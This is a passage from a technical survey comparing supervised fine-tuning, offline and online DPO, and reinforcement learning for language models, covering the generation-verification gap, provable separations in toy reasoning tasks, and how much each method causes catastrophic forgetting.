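Sampling from the model adds no information about the annotators. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. The reward model comes from the comparisons and the base model, which offline training also uses, and the random numbers used in sampling are independent of the annotators. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling.

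In a related result, Swamy and colleagues prove that SPIN with a linear loss has the same expected update as SFT. SPIN raises the probability of a demonstration and lowers that of an answer sampled from the current model. Lowering every sampled answer with equal weight adds nothing to the expected update, just as subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change it in RL. Samples therefore change the expected update only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

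### The online advantage in practice

The experiments trained Pythia language models to summarise forum posts. All preference training used the DPO loss, so the routes differed only in their data. For the online runs, the experimenters drew 25 summaries per prompt from the starting model, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a pair. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same human comparisons as offline DPO, with one extra linear layer. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones. The 2026 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

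| Training | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline DPO and online DPO from the SFT model took the same number of gradient steps. Razin and colleagues' earlier finding that low reward variance slows RL cannot explain the gap, because DPO uses only the ranking of the answers. But these runs did not use a policy gradient, so they test the value of a learned reward and of the model's own samples, not the value of GRPO or PPO.

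### Explanations that fall short

The most obvious explanation is that feedback on the model's own answers is more useful than feedback on someone else's. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not identify a mechanism, because the feedback comes from a reward model trained on existing comparisons.

Another explanation is that offline training fails to keep the model close to its reference. Suppose no annotator compared a third answer, C, with A or B. The preference loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for A, B and C fit the comparisons exactly as well as 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The comparisons do not determine a reward for C either, so the two routes still have the same set of optima. Training runs can still reach different optima, and online training can at least sample C and score it. Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage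 contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap in earlier work, and their own runs all used the same regulariser.

Redundant samples might also make the optimum easier to find. In a test of this idea, adding prompts that nearly tripled the online training set raised the win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the larger.

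The advantage of online DPO did not depend on varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might have benefited more from that variety. The experimenters therefore built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8 per cent on this dataset, and a further online round raised that to 65.2 per cent.

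The results support the idea that reward models generalise better than policies. At 1.4 billion parameters, the likelihood on held-out comparisons was 0.593 for the reward model, 0.567 for a directly fitted policy without a reference, and 0.526 for DPO. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many sampled summaries. These results do not explain why nearly identical networks trained on the same data should differ at all.

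### Checking can be easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, which is the idea that recognising a good answer can be simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires a policy that picks the right direction at every junction.

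A language model faces the same problem at every token. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a policy's score for the next token has to take into account everything that could follow it:

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{\text{completions } y \text{ of } y_{\le t}} \exp r(x,y)$$

Direct fitting has to learn $Q$ from the comparisons, whereas the online route learns only $r$ from them and then uses RL to find the policy, which takes computation but no further human data.

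Fitting a reward function and fitting a policy directly both involve choosing from equally many functions, so the hypothesis relies on the observation that neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If training finds a simple reward function, RL returns a policy that is optimal for it. Swamy and colleagues prove that, when the model can represent these policies, the result is the same as maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline training has to choose among all policies.

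The evidence that checking summaries is simpler than writing them is indirect. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as one the same size as the policy, but using a larger policy improved the summaries.

### Tasks without the gap

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating. In the first of two tests, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* limits summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and a further online round raised this to 23.2 per cent, a gain of 1.3 points. The same step gained 9.6 points with summaries of normal length.

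The other test keeps the length but changes the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. The model does not see the reference. A perfect checker would have to store the reference for every post, and anyone with that list could copy out the best answer. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and the further online round scored 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

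Both results match the prediction, but the tests changed more than the difficulty of checking. With two-word summaries, the 25 samples can differ in fewer ways, so choosing the best and worst helps less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that cannot predict the hidden text gives poor labels, which would remove the advantage under almost any explanation of it.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the best policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, which is larger than in the main comparison. They suggest that the full dataset is still far too small, which leaves the prediction untested.

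### Replies and rival explanations

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge. It proves that a language model can become an accurate checker through DPO-style training without learning to generate correct answers. The implied reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so only the relative change in probability matters. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by ten, raising their total from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$. Each correct answer then scores about 2.3 above the wrong ones, but the model still almost never generates a correct answer.

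Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. Finding such a cycle is believed to be much harder than checking one. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B generated no correct cycles, even though its implied reward ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model.

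They attribute the weaker generalisation of implied rewards to their dependence on the wording of answers. In a simplified analysis with fixed internal representations, raising an answer's implied reward can lower that of a paraphrase with different tokens. An ordinary reward model scores the representation of the whole answer, which is similar for paraphrases. In a test with statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds of reward were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models stayed perfect, while the accuracy of the implied rewards fell to about 2 per cent. When the subject changed instead of the wording, implied rewards did as well as ordinary reward models or better.

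This undermines reward-model accuracy as evidence for the generation–verification gap, because a policy can rank well without generating well. It does not refute the broader claim that a good generator takes more data to learn than a good checker, since the model that ranked cycles almost perfectly was useless at finding them.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the models can represent the right answer. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, they find:

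| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RL at least as good | Either can win |

With the correct reward, RL finds the best policy available to a limited model. DPO finds the policy whose implied reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. With a poor reward model, RL optimises the wrong target, whereas DPO does not use a separate reward model. If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RL and DPO coincide again, but online DPO can beat both. In Shi and colleagues' definition, however, online DPO receives true preferences on the new samples, information that the other methods lack. Unlike Swamy and colleagues, they attribute the ROUGE-L result to a policy too limited for online DPO to improve.

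The same paper proves a version of the data advantage in a small linear model with two-token answers. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO's implied reward is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is about $d^2$ or more. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because the policy's score for the first token includes the value of what might follow, which depends on the base model and so involves many more features.

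This supports the idea that a simple reward can imply a complicated policy, but the proof uses a reward estimator that searches for the best $k$ features, which takes a lot of computation. An estimator that needs less computation has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where DPO's lower limit applies. In tests on a safety dataset with GPT-2 Large, though, reward learning outperformed DPO's implied reward as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

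Imperfect optimisation remains a serious alternative to these statistical explanations. The theorem assumes exact optima, yet a second pass of offline DPO raised the win rate by 2.5 points, so the first had not reached one. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation was equally imperfect in online and offline training. But the same loss can be harder to optimise on some training pairs than on others. Online pairs contrast the best and worst of the model's own answers, while many offline pairs contain answers it would rarely give. Adding prompts showed that more online pairs help little, but it did not rule out that the original online pairs were easier to learn from than the offline ones.

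### When a program does the checking

A program that runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof can give RL information that the demonstrations lack. It can accept a correct solution unlike any demonstration, so the data-processing argument no longer limits RL to what the demonstrations contain. But if the program only compares a final number with an answer key, and the demonstrations used for SFT already contain those numbers, its rewards add no new information.

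Using a program as the checker also removes the need to learn one, which is the step where online training was supposed to save data. RL may still benefit from searching only for policies that satisfy a simple check, but the preference experiments do not measure that benefit. Swamy and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* as further support. In that paper, a program supplied the reward, so an advantage for RL could come from the program's information as well as from the easier search.

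For a program that requires an exact match with a reference answer $a^*$, the link to likelihood is closer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, observe that the expected reward is then simply the probability of that answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big] = \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)$$

The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the policy that maximises this probability also maximises its log-likelihood.

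Across several prompts, the optima coincide only if the model can do its best on all of them at once. Suppose 60 per cent of prompts have the answer A and 40 per cent have the answer B, and the model cannot tell the two kinds apart. Expected reward is highest if it always answers A. Likelihood is highest if it answers A with probability 0.6, although this lowers its accuracy from 60 to 52 per cent.

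The likelihood here is also that of the final answer, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it. SFT on worked solutions instead maximises the likelihood of the particular solutions in the dataset, so the optimal model reproduces their mix of methods.

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on a lower bound of this summed likelihood. Their method samples the model's own reasoning and raises the probability of the reference answer after it, without a reward program. On the MATH test set, the version that averages over several samples did about as well as RL with a program that recognises equivalent expressions. Likelihood training can therefore compete with RL when the model generates its own reasoning. A reward program that recognises equivalent answers still has an advantage where answers can take many forms, since it can accept both "pi" and "3.1415926", while the likelihood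 of a single reference string covers only one of them.

### The same destination at different speeds

Two methods with exactly the same optimum can still produce different models, because real runs stop before reaching it. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* emphasises, likelihood training gives more weight to prompts with a low pass rate than reinforcement learning does.

Suppose one prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and another has a pass rate of 0.01. In the earlier simplified model, log-odds rise at a rate equal to each method's weight. After ten units of time, likelihood training has raised the pass rates to 0.90 and 0.80, while the plain policy gradient has raised them to 0.87 and 0.011. Both methods are moving both pass rates towards 1, but stopping here would produce two very different models.

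Limited rollouts create a further difference, even for methods designed to follow the likelihood gradient. With $N$ rollouts on a prompt with pass rate $p$, MaxRL captures a fraction $1-(1-p)^N$ of that gradient on average. Capturing half of it takes one rollout at a pass rate of 0.5, seven at 0.1 and 69 at 0.01. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore redistributes a fixed number of rollouts across prompts to make these fractions more equal, and corrects for the extra weight that additional rollouts would otherwise give a prompt. On ImageNet, this brought the updates closer to the exact likelihood gradient. On mazes and mathematics, models trained this way solved more problems than models trained with MaxRL on the same total number of rollouts, when both were allowed several attempts.

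## Reasoning tasks on which the two provably learn different things

SFT and RL can learn different things even when training runs to the end, if the example answers leave out something that the model's own attempts contain. Several recent papers prove this for models small enough that their training can be solved analytically. SFT and RL usually differ in both the loss and the data, and in these simple models it is possible to tell which of the two causes the different results.

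### Turning back from a dead end

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) treat reasoning as a search through a graph. A single edge leads from the start to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch passes through $K$ pairs of nodes and ends in a leaf. The two nodes in each pair are joined by $L$ parallel edges, and a single edge joins each pair to the next. One leaf is the target, and the search stops when the model reaches it.

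The model chooses its next edge based only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction of travel. It isn't told which leaf is the target, so the best it can do is try branches at random and leave a wrong one quickly. After pretraining, it makes only legal moves and picks among them with equal probability. Suppose $L = 5$ and the model is retreating from a wrong leaf. At the first node of a pair that it reaches, five edges continue the retreat and one leads back towards the leaf, so it keeps retreating with probability 5/6. At the second node, only one edge continues the retreat and five lead back, so the probability falls to 1/6.

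SFT trains on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. The probability of continuing forwards then approaches 1, but the retreat probabilities stay at 5/6 and 1/6 however long training lasts. The proof rests on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the score of move $a$ in state $s$, where a state is an edge and a direction:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - q(a\mid s)\big)$$

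Here $d(s)$ is the share of training moves that start from $s$, and $q(a\mid s)$ is how often $a$ follows $s$ in the data. A shortest path never turns back, so $d(s) = 0$ for every retreating state, and that state's scores never change.

RL samples whole searches, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and subtracts a penalty for every step. Wei and Kim prove that all the probabilities then approach 1, so the model walks straight to the end of a branch and straight back out. In a state with a good move $a_1$ and a bad move $a_0$, training favours the good one when

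$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[d_x(s)\,\big(h_x(a_0) - h_x(a_1)\big)\big] > 0$$

where $x$ is the target, $d_x(s)$ the expected number of visits to $s$, and $h_x(a)$ the expected number of steps still needed after move $a$.

This holds from the start for forward moves, but it can fail at first for retreats in the middle of a branch. An untrained model often turns round by accident, so when it is heading back to the fork it may not have checked the leaf, and turning again could lead it to the target. As forward moves become reliable, these accidental turns disappear. A retreating model has then almost certainly visited the leaf, so the gradient begins to favour retreat.

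Expected search time is of order $WL^K$ after SFT and $WK$ after RL. With $W = 3$, $K = 3$ and $L = 5$, that is 375 against 9, up to constants. Solving the recurrences for these values gives the actual averages:

| Model | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | about 440 |
| After SFT on shortest paths | about 3,180 |
| After RL | 36 |

SFT makes the search about seven times slower than it is without fine-tuning. If the base model accidentally abandons a retreat, it may soon resume it, but the SFT model goes all the way back to the leaf and has to start over. In Wei and Kim's recurrence, each additional pair multiplies the time to leave a branch by about $(L+1)^2/L$, which is 7.2 for $L = 5$. Their proof therefore gives $L^K$ as a lower bound on the growth.

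This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model stores a separate row of scores for each state, so learning to go forwards has no effect on retreats. In a real network, states share weights, so SFT on forward moves could change retreats for better or worse. The second is that the reward includes a length penalty. Every search continues until it finds the target, so every rollout earns the same reward of 1. A constant reward has no effect on the expected gradient, so all the learning comes from the penalty. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning that checked only for success would keep every rollout and would not change the model on average.

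SFT can still learn to retreat if its training data includes retreats. Wei and Kim prove that SFT on the RL-trained model's searches also reduces the search time to order $WK$. Those searches enter wrong branches and leave them again, so $d(s)$ is no longer zero for retreating states. In a related experiment with six branches, they supplied correct retreats for a random fraction of the retreating states, and the average search time fell as that fraction grew.

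At test time, a separate program that stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction narrows the gap. The SFT model then needs time of order $WKL$, which in the example is 45 compared with 9, again up to constants.

The theorem for RL assumes exact gradients and uses only their sign, but the result also held in simulations that relaxed these assumptions. With $W = K = 15$ and $L = 5$, the search time fell to the predicted 900 steps. PPO on sampled rollouts reached the predicted optimum with a very small length penalty and a limit on the length of each search. A one-layer transformer that started from the same base policy and a model on a graph with branches of unequal length also reached the predicted optimum. All these tests used versions of the same task.

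### What counts as the right next step

In Wei and Kim's task, the reward depends on the whole search. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies RL with a reward for every intermediate step. Its main example is sparse parity, where the input is a row of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The model has to learn which $k$ positions matter.

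Gradient methods have great difficulty learning this function without intermediate steps, so the model multiplies the relevant numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, which takes $\log_2 k$ steps. The model is a one-layer transformer, and training adjusts only its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier number contributes to the next one. A fixed mask limits each step's attention to the step before it.

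Suppose the four relevant numbers are −1, +1, −1 and −1. The correct first step is −1, +1, and the correct answer is their product, −1. Now suppose the model writes +1, +1 as its first step. If the reward checks the second step against what the model wrote, +1 counts as correct, because +1 × +1 = +1. A fixed label would still be −1, which doesn't follow from the model's first step.

In Lyu and colleagues' version of RL, the target follows from the model's own previous step. In their version of SFT, the model also writes its own steps, but the labels are fixed. This isn't ordinary SFT, which uses teacher forcing: at each position the network sees the example's earlier tokens instead of its own. The choice of earlier steps and targets determines how learning proceeds:

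| Training | Earlier steps written by | Target for the next step | How the steps are learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | the dataset | fixed label | together |
| SFT without teacher forcing | the model | fixed label | one after another |
| RL with step rewards | the model | correct continuation of the model's own step | together |
| RL with step rewards from fixed labels | the model | fixed label | can be one after another |

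The proof compares the gradient on relevant and irrelevant positions. Take a first-step token that should equal $x_1x_2$. The network squares a weighted average of its inputs to get the probability of +1. If attention starts out equal across all $d$ inputs, the signal for attending to position $p$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\Big)\,x_1x_2\,x_p\Big]$$

For $p = 1$, this reduces to the average of the product of $x_2$ and the mean of the inputs, which is $1/d$. The result is also $1/d$ for $p = 2$, and it is 0 for every other position. An update that follows the sign of the gradient therefore raises attention to the two relevant positions and lowers it everywhere else. With 20 inputs and a step size of 5, a single update raises the attention on each relevant position from 0.05 to 0.4998, close to the ideal value of 0.5.

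The same comparison works for later steps if the target follows from the numbers in the model's input. If the labels are fixed and an earlier step is wrong, the target has no useful relation to those numbers, so the model has to learn the earlier step first. Lyu and colleagues checked this with 20 inputs, 16 of them relevant, and 50,000 training examples. In RL, the first gradient had the right sign for all four steps. In SFT without teacher forcing, only the first step had a gradient at the first update, only the second at the next, and so on.

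Learning each step in one update, or the whole chain in one, depends on following only the sign of the gradient, so that a signal of size $1/d$ moves the weights as much as a large one. With a small or noisy sample, the sign could be wrong.

The result for RL also requires a checker that can compute the correct continuation of a wrong step. The same paper proves that parity is hard to learn when only the final answer is rewarded. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A gradient of limited size can correlate strongly with only a few of the $2^d$ possible functions, and the gradient's variance across these functions is at most $M/2^d$, where $M$ bounds the average squared gradient of the model's output. For $d = 20$, that is less than a millionth of $M$, so the gradient contains almost no information about which positions matter.

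Lyu and colleagues caution against reading their result as a pure comparison of RL and SFT. It supports the narrower conclusion that training on the model's own steps works well if the feedback fits those steps.

### Worked solutions that are rare in the data

The hardness result applies to a model that knows nothing about the function it has to learn, but pretraining can give the model some knowledge of it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) train a model on the parity of all $d$ inputs, using a mixture of short and long answers. Short answers give only the final product, while long answers give the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, up to the final one. Let $q$ be the share of long answers.

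Long answers are easy to learn because each new token is the previous one multiplied by one more input. Short answers require the whole product at once, so the model only guesses. After next-token training, it writes a long, correct answer with probability $q$, the share of long answers in the training data, and otherwise a short guess that is right half the time. Its accuracy when sampling is therefore $q + (1-q)/2$, or 62.5 per cent at $q = 0.25$.

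If the model instead picks the most likely token each time (greedy decoding), it does no better than chance. Long answers always start with $x_1$, and short guesses start with it half the time, so $x_1$ is the most likely first token. The probability of continuing after it is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)/2} = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

which is 0.4 at $q = 0.25$. The model therefore stops and gives $x_1$ as its answer. It continues only if $q$ is above 1/3, and then its greedy answers are always correct. A model that already knows how to compute the parity can thus appear to know nothing about it.

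The RL method in the theorem is STaR, which repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning over several rounds. Every long answer passes the check, but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. If $q$ starts at 0.25, one round raises the share of long answers to 0.4, which is enough for perfect greedy answers. Getting perfect greedy answers from $q = 0.01$ takes six rounds. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of $(1-q)/q$.

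To prove that training follows this path, Tsilivis and colleagues replace the transformer with a separate linear model for each position in the answer. Training each model is then a convex problem, which gradient descent is known to solve. The theorem uses a checker that verifies the whole worked solution, not just its last token.

Experiments with transformers gave the same threshold of about 1/3. With 50 inputs and $q = 0.25$, greedy accuracy was still near 50 per cent after about ten million training sequences. GRPO with a reward for the final answer then raised it to 100 per cent using a tiny fraction as many sequences. When GRPO started too early in pretraining, answers grew longer but did not always become correct.

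Five-digit multiplication followed the same pattern, and greedy accuracy rose from near zero to about 100 per cent. With seven-digit numbers and $q = 0.1$, the model never learned the long form during pretraining, and RL also failed.

STaR uses the ordinary SFT loss, so the gain in this theorem comes from training on the model's own checked answers. With better data, in which three quarters of the training answers were long, next-token prediction alone reached perfect accuracy.

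The mix of training problems can matter as much as the mix of answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that is given two separate chains of nodes and a starting point on one of them, and is rewarded only for naming the end of that chain. If enough problems start near the end, policy-gradient training teaches the model to follow the chain node by node, and the model can then do so over longer distances than it saw in training. If such problems are too rare, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after training time exponential in the chain's length.

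Ran-Milo and colleagues use no length penalty, so a model that wandered back and forth along the right chain could earn almost full reward. With training, the model still learns to take the direct route. A length penalty like the one in Wei and Kim's task is therefore not always needed for a model to learn an efficient search.

### Whether the loss or the data makes the difference

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) show most clearly that the data matters, in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. Their model has to find a path between two nodes of a graph that it knows only from training. They assume its choice of next node depends only on the target and the current node.

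The model that minimises the SFT loss reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If eight of the ten training paths that pass through node 7 towards a target go next to node 12 and the other two go to node 30, the model chooses those nodes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If a combination of target and current node never occurs in the data, every choice of next node fits equally well, so combining parts of different paths into a new one does not lower the loss.

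Wang and colleagues prove that when RL uses a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty, its loss at each step equals the SFT loss on the valid paths just sampled. RL's advantage then has to come from the paths it discovers. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, SFT learned some rare moves poorly even though they appeared in its data, and the RL-trained models learned them better.

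RL has two advantages in this comparison, however. It starts from the SFT model, and its reward program can check any path against the full graph, including connections missing from the SFT data. The equivalence also does not hold for GRPO, which gives wrong answers negative weight.

In most of these tasks, SFT does as well as RL once its training data includes searches with retreats or a larger share of long solutions. But producing that data can depend on the objective. Every sampled search succeeds in Wei and Kim's task, so training has to favour short searches, either through a length penalty in RL or by keeping only the shortest samples for SFT.

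### From small models to language models

These theorems prove that a policy can fit every demonstration perfectly and still lack a skill it needs after a mistake, and that a reward can be enough to teach that skill without any demonstration of it. They do not establish how often either happens in language models, because the size of each gap depends on the chosen task. In Wei and Kim's graph, for example, adding enough pairs of nodes can make the gap arbitrarily large.

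Real SFT data is also less clean than a set of shortest paths. Solutions sampled from reasoning models often contain false starts and corrections, which makes them more like the searches in Wei and Kim's distillation theorem. The separation applies best to polished textbook solutions. Even there, a language model's pretraining text includes people correcting themselves, and its shared weights may carry that habit over to new problems.

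Most of the proofs also ignore how much sampling RL needs. With exact gradients, RL learns from events that a real run might never sample. The earlier bounds based on the base model's likelihood show how many samples it can take to see such events. Step rewards like those of Lyu and colleagues are hard to obtain outside mathematics and programming, because a checker must judge how to continue from a flawed step.

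Tsilivis and colleagues ran the most direct test on a pretrained language model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with SFT, keeping the worked solution in only 5 per cent of the examples. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with worked solutions in every example. GRPO then closed the gap quickly, even when it started after a single pass of SFT, and the answers grew longer, as the theory predicts.

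After that point the theory no longer explains the results. Accuracy kept rising beyond the SFT baseline, and the final answers no longer resembled the training solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was by then drawing on its pretraining. For the harder MATH problems, they suspect that the Llama models they used had trained heavily on that dataset before release, which makes it hard to tell how much RL recovered from the SFT examples and how much the models already knew.

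## How far each method moves the model, and what it forgets

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on mathematics can make it worse at following instructions or writing code. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In most direct comparisons, RL causes less of it than SFT. The leading explanation is that RL leaves the model closer to where it started, because RL can only reweight answers the model already gives, whereas SFT pulls the model towards a fixed distribution from another source.

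### Two correct answers and one demonstration

Suppose a base model can give three answers to a prompt. A and B are both correct and have probabilities 0.40 and 0.10, while C is wrong and has probability 0.50. The dataset happens to contain only B, so SFT trains on B. RL rewards A and B equally. Both methods stop once the correct answers have a total probability of 0.99.

KL divergence has two directions. The forward KL from the base model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, averages the log-ratio of the probabilities over the base model's answers. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, averages it over the trained model's answers. With natural logarithms, the results are:

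| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest model that is 99% correct | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Plain policy gradient | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.72 | 0.76 |
| SFT on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.20 | 2.16 |

The closest model scales A and B up by the same factor. The last two rows show the results of following the exact gradients when each answer has its own adjustable score. The policy gradient changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability, which favours A, so it does not quite reach the closest model. SFT moves the model much further because it has to remove A as well as C. The choice of demonstration matters more than the choice of loss in this example, since the forward KL after SFT would have been only about 1.9 if the dataset had contained A instead of B.

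If training reaches perfect accuracy, the reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = -\ln p + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the initial accuracy. The first part is the same for every perfect model. The second part comes from changing the proportions among the correct answers, and it is zero for the closest perfect model. For SFT on B, the two parts are 0.69 and 1.61. The earlier split of a worked solution's bits has the same form. The first part grows as $p$ falls, so on a hard task even the closest perfect model can be far from the base model.

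*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the policy gradient converges to the correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The proof treats each update as fitting the current policy restricted to its correct answers. It assumes that these fits are exact or nearly exact, and that the policies form an exponential family, which neural networks generally do not. The policy-gradient row in the table differs from the closest model because small gradient steps do not carry out that fit.

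### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting in the language model, they tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because a single training run could favour either method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and forgetting.

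RL raised scores on the new tasks while scores on the old tasks stayed nearly constant. SFT also raised scores on the new tasks, but it lowered scores on the old ones, most sharply in mathematics. On the chemistry task, SFT showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger models started from higher scores.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the experimenters needed a task small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times. They pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown. For a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on the clothing images.

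Forward KL, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting for both methods with a single curve ($R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is a perfect fit). Reverse KL did nearly as well, at 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting less well, at 0.71.

The correlation alone doesn't show that KL divergence causes forgetting, so the experimenters also changed the SFT training data. For each digit image, they calculated the fully correct label distribution closest to the pretrained network's, and ran SFT on labels sampled from it. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that the distribution the model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

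Researchers still dispute how reliably KL divergence predicts forgetting outside this toy task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across two small language models and three tasks ($R^2$ of about 0.27). Pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation, because typical KL values differed more than tenfold between tasks. But even within a single model and task, a higher KL did not always mean more forgetting. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned general knowledge, SFT on its own saved answers gave a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks, while SFT on another model's answers gave a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL-trained model kept more of its earlier skill than an SFT-trained one despite a larger KL divergence.

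### Forgetting after one task and after seven

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT, using correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the SFT data. They trained on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

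| Trained task | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT learned instruction following better than RL, which could partly explain why it also forgot more in that case. This does not explain the Countdown result, where SFT learned less than RL and still forgot more.

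The direction of these results is surprising because RL's objective would seem to cause more forgetting than SFT's. As Lambert explains, SFT minimises the forward KL from the target policy to the model, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL. Minimising the forward KL usually spreads a model over everything the target does, whereas minimising the reverse KL lets it settle on one part. Chen and colleagues found the expected pattern with a single bell curve that had to move to a new place. It lost slightly more of its overlap with the old position under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64). With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reverse KL could move the second and leave the first almost intact. Forward KL took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. However, the forward-KL run used a learning rate 15 times higher, because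 at the lower rate it failed to learn the new task.

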